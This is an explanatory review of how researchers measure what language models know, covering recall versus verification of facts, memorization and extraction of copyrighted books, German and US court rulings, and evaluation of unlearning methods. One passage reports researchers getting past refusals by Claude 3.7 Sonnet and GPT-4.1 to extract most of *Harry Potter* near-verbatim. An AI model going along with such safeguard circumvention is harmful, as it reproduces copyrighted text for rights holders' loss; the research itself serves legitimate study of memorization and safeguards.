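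Tao and colleagues' experiment on abstaining is more convincing because the model has to write out an answer. They prompted models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and more than half of Llama-3-8B's replies on DBpedia were "unsure", empty or otherwise uninformative. They then blocked "unsure" and similar tokens and let the model continue from its next most probable informative token. On popular subjects, Llama-3-70B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. The gain varied widely across the nine models, and Mistral-7B's accuracy rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%.

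A prompt that allows "unsure" can hide facts that a model would otherwise state. It also prevents wrong answers, which the recovery figures don't count. *Head-to-Tail* (2023), the benchmark that supplied the questions and the "unsure" instruction, found that the option significantly reduced false answers. That benchmark was designed to measure confident knowledge, so it could reasonably treat abstaining as a failure. But a tester who wants to know whether a model can state a fact at all can't tell from an "unsure" answer.

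Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), whose paper shares the title *On the Tip of the Tongue* with Ruscio and Thompson's, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it by greedy decoding. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third when that token had ranked below the top thousand.

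A first token can also reveal the answer, since a model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could guess Paris without having stored the fact. As a control, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each model both the correct opening and the opening of the other question's answer, such as "L" for London. They matched the two openings by the probability the model had assigned them, and used only questions where the correct opening was not among the model's leading candidates. Four models continued the correct opening with more certainty than the other in 60–67% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. The models therefore recognized some correct openings, though far from reliably.

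Llama-3.1-8B could recognize the right opening, but it gained little from searching through possible first characters without the answer, because it was usually more certain about its own wrong opening. Reasoning helped more. With 16 tries, the model solved 77% of the errors that giving it the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors.

### Checking a fact is easier than stating it

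Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied the difference between stating a fact and judging whether a proposed answer is right, which they call the generation-verification gap. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, so that no model could already have been trained on them. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences per fact. They then tested whether each model could state the answer, accept the right one and reject a wrong one.

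**Acquisition.** All eight models learned to judge answers before they could state them. At one stage, a model could judge well above chance yet state almost none of the answers. More training usually closed this gap, but it persisted throughout in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. The training loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the training sentences under teacher forcing, could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a tester who tracked only likelihood would not have seen when either ability appeared.

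Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and leveled off higher, especially in larger models. This time, the likelihood of the original sentences fell along with the ability to state the facts, but it did not indicate how well the models could still judge them.

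*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split after fine-tuning for a particular field. The share of trivia questions answered with an exact match fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. Not all of this drop can be attributed to lost recall, because the two formats used different questions and exact-match scoring also penalizes changes in answer style.

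In the last phase, the researchers rewrote the training sentences with a new answer to each question. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one, yet when asked, they accepted both as correct. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was wrong. A tester who read only the models' written answers would have concluded that the old fact was gone.

A tendency to say yes could inflate this last result, but a test on commercial models suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a given position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than the song that had held that position a week earlier or later. A general tendency to say yes would affect both kinds of wrong answer, so it wouldn't by itself explain the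 difference.

The gap also appeared on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted it 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84% for judging. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a guess between yes and no is right half the time and a guessed score almost never is. If the model recognized a share *f* of the scores and guessed on the rest, then

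f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.84, so f = 0.68

Under this simple model, the gap is 18 points instead of 34. Partial knowledge could still explain some of that gap, since a language model that has stored only who won can reject a score that has the other team winning.

More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve either ability in this study, which seems to conflict with the large gains that Calderon and colleagues found. But they compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas the 50% for basketball scores already included some. There may also be fewer related facts to help a model recall an exact score than to help it recall a king or a band.

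### What would show that a fact is absent?

Failure on one prompt is weak evidence that a fact is absent, and even several failures can mislead. GPT-5-mini failed both storage tests on about 17% of the Wikipedia facts. When it was allowed to reason, it correctly answered all four questions about nearly a fifth of those facts. Calderon and colleagues think the model inferred these answers from other facts, but accept that their tests may have missed some facts it had stored.

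The ability to judge a fact appeared earliest in training and lasted longest, so failing to recognize the right answer is better evidence that a model hasn't stored the fact than failing to state it. The wrong answers have to be as plausible as the right one, because a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France without any knowledge of geography. A single yes-or-no question is also weak evidence about a single fact, so a tester would need many wrong alternatives for each fact, or an average over many facts of the same kind.

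That average needs a baseline from facts the model can't have learned. For basketball scores, the tester could use games played after the model's training ended. If the model distinguished true scores from false ones no better for 2013 games than for these later ones, its verdicts would be no evidence that it had stored the 2013 scores. The same kind of baseline works for page openings, first tokens and repeated tries with reasoning, and would show how much each prompt reveals about the answer.

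A baseline score on all of these would be good evidence that a user couldn't get the facts out by prompting. The weights could still contain them, because a probe can rank answers that a model never writes, and further training can sometimes bring back facts that a developer tried to remove.

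## How much training text has a model memorized, and who can get it out?

A model can state a fact in any wording, but copyright and privacy disputes usually depend on exact words. A publisher may want to know whether a model has memorized a novel and whether a customer could get the model to reproduce it. A model has memorized a passage if its weights encode that particular text, which gives the passage an unusually high probability. Even then, it may be impossible to extract the passage in any realistic number of tries.

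### One try or many

The standard extraction test gives a model 50 tokens of training text and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 50, about 38 words. Developers report this measure when they release models. The test takes little compute because it needs only one try per passage, but a passage fails if the output has a single misplaced comma.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 1 13B. Under greedy decoding, the model's continuation differs slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so the passage fails. When the model samples from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the exact text has a probability of 0.143, or about one in seven. The chance of getting it at least once in ten tries is

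1 − (1 − 0.143)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79

The 0.143 is the passage's extraction probability, which a tester with the weights can compute by teacher forcing, without sampling.

Researchers still have to decide how high an extraction probability must be to count. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* sets the threshold at 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries. This sounds lenient, but the probability of a passage is a product of 50 numbers. A model that gives every true token a probability of 90% gives the whole passage only

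0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 = 0.5%

To have a 0.1% chance of generating all 50 tokens, the model has to average about 87% per token. No more than three of the tokens can have a probability as low as 10%, even if all the others have a probability of 100%.

To check that a model can't do this with text it has never seen, the researchers ran Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. Apart from these, none of the roughly 62,000 passages in one of the novels had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of the threshold.

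### Telling memory from prediction

A threshold of 0.1% is safe for 50 tokens of a novel, but it can be far too low for shorter passages. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after those data end. When the model had to produce ten tokens, greedy decoding reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones. The model can't have memorized the new ones, so ordinary prediction could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that was later found to be in the training data.

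The prompt can also produce false evidence of memorization. A model asked to repeat a text in its prompt copies old and new texts equally well. A less obvious case is a published method that counts a text as memorized if a search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model write it. The method succeeds with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then succeeded equally well with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The method therefore can't show that the model memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

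Cooper and colleagues therefore propose setting the threshold using similar text that the model can't have seen. They paired each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author. They removed old quotations from the newer books, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and used the highest remaining probability as the threshold. The four thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, or an average of about 29% to 38% per token. The earlier threshold of 0.1% requires an average of 87% per token, so it must have missed a lot of memorized text.

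With these thresholds, the model had memorized more than half of two of the books, *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%) and *The Hunger Games* (53.3%). It had also memorized 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold is the highest value in one newer book, so its error rate is unknown, and another control book might have given a different threshold. The results don't depend on the exact threshold, though. Raising it 100,000-fold still left 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* above it.

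Nobody could get most of this text out by sampling. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Sampling would recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. Cooper and colleagues now call a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched threshold and a tester could generate it within a stated number of tries.

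### What a membership test shows

A membership test asks only whether a text was in the training data. The simplest kind uses the model's loss on the text, which is the average of −ln(probability) over its tokens under teacher forcing, and treats a low loss as a sign of membership. For a 50-token passage *a* after a prefix *q*,

loss = −ln P(a | q) ÷ 50

If the decoding scheme is unchanged, an extraction probability of 0.1% corresponds to a loss of 0.14, and a probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to a loss of 0.97. Predictable text has a low loss even if the model never trained on it, so the test needs the same comparison with unseen text.

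A low loss also doesn't show which copy of a text the model trained on. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet four short stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* passed the 0.1% threshold. They were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, and were probably in Phi 4's training data from other sources. A high loss doesn't prove that a text was absent from training either, because models memorize only some of what they train on. Even correctly identifying a text as training data doesn't show that anyone can extract it.

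### Counting near-copies

A publisher would still be concerned if a model reproduced a page with one dash changed. In the *Gatsby* example, the greedy continuation, with a probability of 0.148, and a third version, with 0.067, are both near-copies of the original. Counting them along with the exact text brings the total probability to 0.358 and raises the chance of at least one hit in ten tries from 79% to about 99%.

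A full count would include every continuation within a set distance of the original. The researchers allowed up to five edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Scoring each version separately is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing one or two tokens in a 50-token passage already gives more than a trillion versions.

Sampling avoids listing the versions, but it takes many samples when near-copies are rare. If they have a combined probability of 1%, a tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Reliably estimating a combined probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage. The researchers instead used a form of beam search that follows the 20 most probable partial continuations and adds up the probabilities of the near-copies it finds. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The total is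 a lower bound because the search misses some versions. For the *Gatsby* passage, it was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

The researchers then applied four versions of the test to passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The table shows the share of passages each version counted as extracted.

| Test | Exact text only | Up to five edits allowed |
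|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strictest test found less than a quarter of the passages the broadest one found. The rates stayed near zero on articles published after the model was trained, so the broader tests weren't just counting predictable text.

The difference can be much larger for a single passage. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed the threshold only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was outside the top 40 at its position. The near-copies of one such passage had a combined probability of more than 0.85, but a test for exact matches alone would have shown no risk. Many of the differences between the near-copies and the original text were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

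Exact matching missed more memorized text in larger Llama 2 models. Counting near-copies added 76 passages of *The Great Gatsby* for the model with 7 billion parameters and 1,606 for the one with 70 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models may have learned several editions of the book, or more of the ways spelling and punctuation vary.

### From passages to a whole book

Average rates like these are a poor guide to any particular book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. In each book, they tested 100-token passages starting about every ten characters. They calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters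 that fall inside at least one passage above a given extraction probability.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, in three models trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
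|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorized little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, coverage of most books was below 2% at the 0.1% threshold. The most memorized books were often famous ones, whose text appears in many places online. But popularity and model size don't fully explain how much of a book a model memorizes. At the same threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% and 5.8% for DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size. The researchers attribute such differences to training choices, which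 can include how thoroughly a developer removes duplicate texts.

Coverage also depends on how long a prefix the tester supplies. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token ones. Longer prefixes didn't have this effect on unseen text. In a 2025 novel, only the copyright notice ever passed the threshold.

Even when coverage is high, a reader may be unable to get the book out of the model, because the tester supplies the true preceding text for every passage. A reader would need at least half the book to recover the other half. In a stricter test, the model gets only the opening and must continue from its own output, so an early mistake can make the rest diverge from the original.

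Llama 3.1 70B passed that stricter test on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the chapter headings and the start of the first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D", it wrote a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The method is a deterministic beam search, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat it. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

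### What comes out of a deployed system

Most people use AI through a company's website or programming interface, where they can't see probabilities or run beam search. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book and tried to get the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers got around the refusals.

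Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The table gives their main results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers generating the text after each system began to comply.

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
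| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures don't show which systems had memorized more, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each one. The four models are also more than a year old, and their successors may behave differently.

The researchers tried to extract 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, but recovered 10% or less in most runs. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reproduced at least 94% of *Harry Potter* and *1984*, both still in copyright in the United States, and of *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, both in the public domain. As a control, the researchers also tried a novel from July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none of the systems could continue even its opening.

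A small percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. Some outputs also follow a book without copying it. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* but wrote scenes with the same characters and events in different words. Ahmed and colleagues note that copyright covers more than near-verbatim copying, so these outputs may matter legally too.

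### Why a low yield says little about the weights

A user of a guarded system sees a passage only if the model writes it and the safeguards let it through:

chance of seeing the passage = chance that the model writes it × chance that it gets through

Suppose a model would write a passage in half of all tries, and a filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 copies. Users see the passage once in 2,000 tries, the same as with an unfiltered model whose extraction probability is 0.05%, so they can't tell the two models apart from the output alone. If the filter blocks every copy, users never see the passage, however well the model has memorized it.

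GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its low figure of 4% reflects where it refused as well as what it had memorized. It also sometimes rejected a request and later accepted the same one. When Ahmed and colleagues made more attempts and supplied more of each book's text, they recovered more from GPT-4.1, although its weights were the same.

Even when a chat model doesn't refuse, its interface makes extraction harder. The model tends to answer a fragment of text instead of continuing it, and the user has little control over decoding. Some services also filter the output. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to a page about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. The amount extracted from a deployed system is therefore only a lower bound on what its weights hold. Someone with the weights could avoid the company's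 filters and compute extraction probabilities directly. Unlearning has a similar problem, because repeated sampling can turn up text that a single answer doesn't reveal.

### Does a copy in the weights count?

Courts have to decide whether memorized text inside a model is legally a copy, or whether only text in its output can be one. They also have to decide whether an exception to copyright permits the copying. Much of the dispute in the United States is about fair use, an exception that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission.

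On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit over the lyrics of nine songs, brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the models behind ChatGPT contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and it held that such memorization is a reproduction under copyright law. OpenAI had argued that users are responsible for what the chatbot writes, but RTÉ reports that the court found GEMA entitled to compensation for the copies in both the models and the outputs.

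German law lets people copy works for text and data mining, but the Munich Regional Court found that this exception covers neither ChatGPT's memorization of song lyrics nor its outputs, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains. The court also accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a model. It still made providers responsible for preventing further infringement, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

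OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported a second victory for GEMA in the regional court that issued the first judgment. The second case concerned six songs and the music generator Suno, and that decision is not final either. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again treated memorization in the model as copying. The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which also store a work in altered form and lose some detail. This contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

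In June 2025, two judges of the same federal trial court in California ruled, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training a language model on copyrighted books can be fair use, with limits. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted how little evidence the plaintiffs had of a model reproducing their books. The measurements suggest why some plaintiffs may have had trouble finding such evidence. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff against Meta, stayed below 0.4% in every model tested. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Coates, another plaintiff. The researchers who tested the 200 books conclude that a class action is a poor fit for claims about memorization, because the facts differ by book and by model.

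The same researchers, who include legal scholars, argue that a model may be an infringing copy or derivative work of a book it has largely memorized, even if nobody has a practical way to get the text out. In the two 2025 rulings, the courts were not receptive to the idea that a model is a derivative work. If a later court accepted it and fair use did not apply, each download of an open-weight model could count as distributing a copy of every book the model had memorized. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order the model destroyed.

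A federal appeals court has since ruled on fair use in AI training for the first time. Ross Intelligence had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to build an AI search tool for lawyers. The Third Circuit upheld the finding of infringement (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*) on 29 September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*), so the ruling doesn't settle whether text memorized by a language model is a copy.

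The legal rule determines which measurement matters. If a copy in the weights counts even when nobody can extract it, the relevant figure for *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B is 68.5%. If only outputs count, the figure is closer to the 12.3% that 100,000 tries per passage would recover, and a company's filters could lower it further. The Munich court held that the model contains a work because people can get the work back out, and the lyrics in the OpenAI case came out in response to simple prompts. That reasoning doesn't clearly support either figure, because it doesn't settle whether a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ counts, which the weights encode but no user will ever see by sampling.

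## Does a model that passes an unlearning test still hold the knowledge?

A developer may want to remove material that a model has memorized, such as a novel, somebody's private data or dangerous instructions. The surest way is to remove it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but that costs too much to repeat for every complaint. Unlearning methods instead alter the finished model, aiming to bring it close to what retraining would have produced. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trace the idea to the European Union's data protection law, which lets people ask companies to delete their data.

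An unlearned model may fail to give an answer because the information is no longer in its weights (removal) or because the information is still there but the model doesn't output it (suppression). A single greedy answer can't distinguish the two. Testers can sample more answers from the same weights, or train the model a little further and see whether the knowledge returns.

### What unlearning methods change

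Most methods train the model on two collections of text at once: the forget set, and a retain set of material it should keep. Training lowers the sum

forget loss + λ × retain loss

where λ sets how much the retained material counts. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retained texts, or a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

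Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so it lowers the teacher-forced likelihood of the forget texts. As Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, explains, its updates can grow out of control as the likelihood falls, and the model can collapse. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, weakens its own push as it goes. If *r* is the current probability of a forget text divided by its original probability, the push is proportional to

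r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

With β = 0.5, once a text's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, training pushes it down only 18% as strongly as it did at the start.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's hidden states at a chosen layer toward a random direction for texts to be forgotten, and holds the states for retained texts in place. Other methods train the model to say "I don't know" or to give wrong answers.

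Gradient ascent and NPO lower the same quantity that a likelihood test measures. A low likelihood for the forget texts therefore shows that the training worked as designed, but it is only weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge. The usual scores for model editing have a similar weakness, because editing raises the likelihood of the new fact and the scores then measure that likelihood.

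### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks dominate the field. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, describe their designs.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | How it learned the material | Main measures of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about some of 200 invented authors | Fine-tuning | Likelihood of the answer, word overlap with it, comparison with a retrained model |
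| MUSE | Harry Potter books or BBC news articles | Fine-tuning | Continuing a passage, answering questions about it, a membership test |
| WMDP | Knowledge that could help with weapons or cyberattacks | Pretraining | Multiple choice |

TOFU tests facts about invented authors, so researchers can fine-tune a second copy of the model without the forget set and see how a model that never learned those facts behaves. This is a large advantage over WMDP, where the same comparison is impractical because the material is scattered through the original training data.

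Each measure can mislead. Klochkov found a method that made a model worse at answering questions about MUSE's forget set, with little loss on MUSE's own check of retained ability. But the model's score on MMLU, the general exam, also fell. Klochkov concludes that MUSE may have too few measures to judge such methods.

Accuracy on WMDP can fall because the model stops answering. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied a gradient-ascent method to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 71% to 3%, although random guessing would score 25%. The model was correct on 59% of the questions it did answer. Together, these figures imply that it answered only about one question in twenty.

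Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect in *Leak@k* when they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12% of the time, compared with 63% after unlearning with RMU and 94% after unlearning with NPO. They also give an example in which an unlearned model picked the wrong letter, then wrote an explanation containing part of the right answer.

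Word overlap has the opposite fault, because it can indicate a leak where there is none. In one TOFU question, the reference answer gives an author's genre as historical fiction. A reply that repeated the sentence but replaced "historical fiction" with "fantasy" scored 0.8 out of 1. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore had a second model judge whether a reply implied the correct answer.

Researchers have begun to test the measures themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests whether a measure can separate models trained with the forget set from models trained without it, and whether its results hold after the weights are changed. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures in this way, using 30 small models of each kind. The measure that ranked first is based on internal states and was proposed in the same paper. For models that also process images,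 *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) found that fill-in-the-blank and classification questions distinguished the two kinds of model poorly.

### Sampling the same model many times

A MUSE question asks for the new number of route 666, a bus to Hel in Poland. After unlearning with NPO, the model's greedy decoding produced an unrelated sentence about debris. But at least one of 64 samples from the same model began with the correct number, 669.

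Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a measure for this, called leak@k. They give each sampled reply a score *S* between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals, and define

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

This is the score a user should expect for the worst leak among *k* samples. The estimate averages the highest score over every possible group of *k* from a larger set of *n* samples.

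Suppose a tester draws four samples that score 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and wants leak@2. There are six possible pairs. The highest score is 0.9 in three of them, 0.4 in two and 0.1 in one, so the estimate is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 6 = 0.6. The average single sample scores only 0.375. With many samples, listing the groups takes too long, but a formula gives the same result. If the scores in ascending order are s₁ to sₙ, and s₀ = 0, then

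leak@k ≈ Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) × (1 − C(j−1, k) ÷ C(n, k))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If every score is 0 or 1 and *c* of the samples leak, this reduces to 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k). With one leak in ten samples, leak@1 is 0.1 and leak@5 is 0.5.

They had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn 20 of TOFU's 200 authors, then sampled 200 replies to each question at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff. The table gives the results for the main methods, several of which are variants of NPO or gradient ascent. "Retrained" is the copy trained without data on those 20 authors.

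| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain set) | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

An average over single samples would have missed leaks from questions that seemed safe under greedy decoding. After NPO, the model leaked the answer to 19% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of samples. The two rates are close because questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in about 11% of samples, while questions that had leaked did so in only 62% of samples.

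The leaks were also spread unevenly across questions. If every question had the same 20.6% chance of leaking per sample, eight samples would expose 84% of the answers. They actually exposed 48%, so some answers leaked readily and others almost never.

The amount of leakage depends on the decoding scheme. With a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with *k* even at a temperature of 1, because the sampler kept only the most probable tokens. A company can impose such a setting on users of a closed model, but anyone who has the weights can choose another.

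Reisizadeh and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model that happens to sample one right token can go on to produce a whole forgotten answer. In a MUSE question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, the forgotten answer was £45.50. Only two of 500 samples leaked it. In those two, the model gave "4" a probability of about 18% after the pound sign, and "5" about 64% after that. Unlearning had mostly stopped the model from starting the answer but had left much of the rest in place.

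### How much of the leak is luck?

The retrained model also produced the new bus number, 669, in one of its 64 samples, although its greedy answer was a meaningless string of codes. In two other MUSE examples that Reisizadeh and colleagues print, about stolen data and job cuts, the retrained model again produced the right figure given enough samples. It may have guessed, or picked up related facts from the rest of its training data.

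On TOFU, the retrained model's leak@128 was 0.622. Most of what the unlearned models leaked in 128 tries could therefore have come from guessing, helped by familiarity with the other 180 authors and perhaps by the judge's mistakes. The gap between the original and retrained models is 0.264 at 128 samples, and a fairer measure is how much of that gap remains after unlearning. GradDiff left 81% of it and NPO left 47%. BLUR-NPO and LoUK scored below the retrained model, so this test gives no evidence that they left any knowledge behind. *Leak@k* claims in its abstract that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the comparison with the retrained model doesn't support a claim that strong.

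Multiple-choice tests need a baseline even more. A model that guesses at random among four options will choose the right one at least once in eight tries 90% of the time, so a rising leak@k on WMDP's questions could be entirely due to chance.

A model that scores far below the retrained model can reveal the fact it was meant to lose. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) counts a fact as fully removed if the weights would have been the same had the fact been different, apart from the randomness of training. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a model that had fully lost this fact would have the same weights if the true year had been 1949. A model trained never to say "1948" fails this condition, because someone could work out the answer from the year it avoids.

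*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports this kind of overshoot on TOFU. Gradient ascent and NPO left the model's predictions several times further from a retrained model's than methods designed to restore the earlier predictions did. Whether overshoot matters depends on the purpose of the unlearning. A person who asked a company to erase their data may object if the model avoids their name in a way that reveals something was removed. A developer trying to keep a weapon recipe out of a chatbot's replies would mostly be content with overshoot.

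### A remedy for repeated sampling

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a method called RULE. It runs for three rounds, and each round samples replies from the partly unlearned model, adds the ones that leak to the forget set and unlearns again. On TOFU, RULE cut leak@128 to 0.041 without reducing the model's score on retained authors. The next-best method, PMC, had a leak@128 of 0.149, and its score on retained authors fell by about a third.

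The test on TOFU favors RULE, though, because RULE trained on the same questions that the test asks, and the entailment model that scored the test had also picked the training examples. On MUSE, the researchers generated separate questions for training, and the gain was much smaller. Starting from a BLUR-NPO model, RULE lowered leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68, but leak@1 rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and the score on retained material fell from 0.24 to 0.20. RULE also took about two hours on TOFU, compared with ten minutes for the first round of unlearning alone.

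A model may still hold knowledge that never appears in its answers, however many a tester samples. After NPO, the WMDP model answered the biology questions with gibberish, and its leak score was zero at every *k*. Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that NPO had removed the knowledge. But Hu and colleagues had applied a version of NPO to the same base model, Zephyr-7B, and the score for its written answers to WMDP questions fell from 5.92 to 1 on a scale of 1 to 10. After a little further training on related public text that didn't contain the answers, the score rose to 5.08.

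### Rounding the weights

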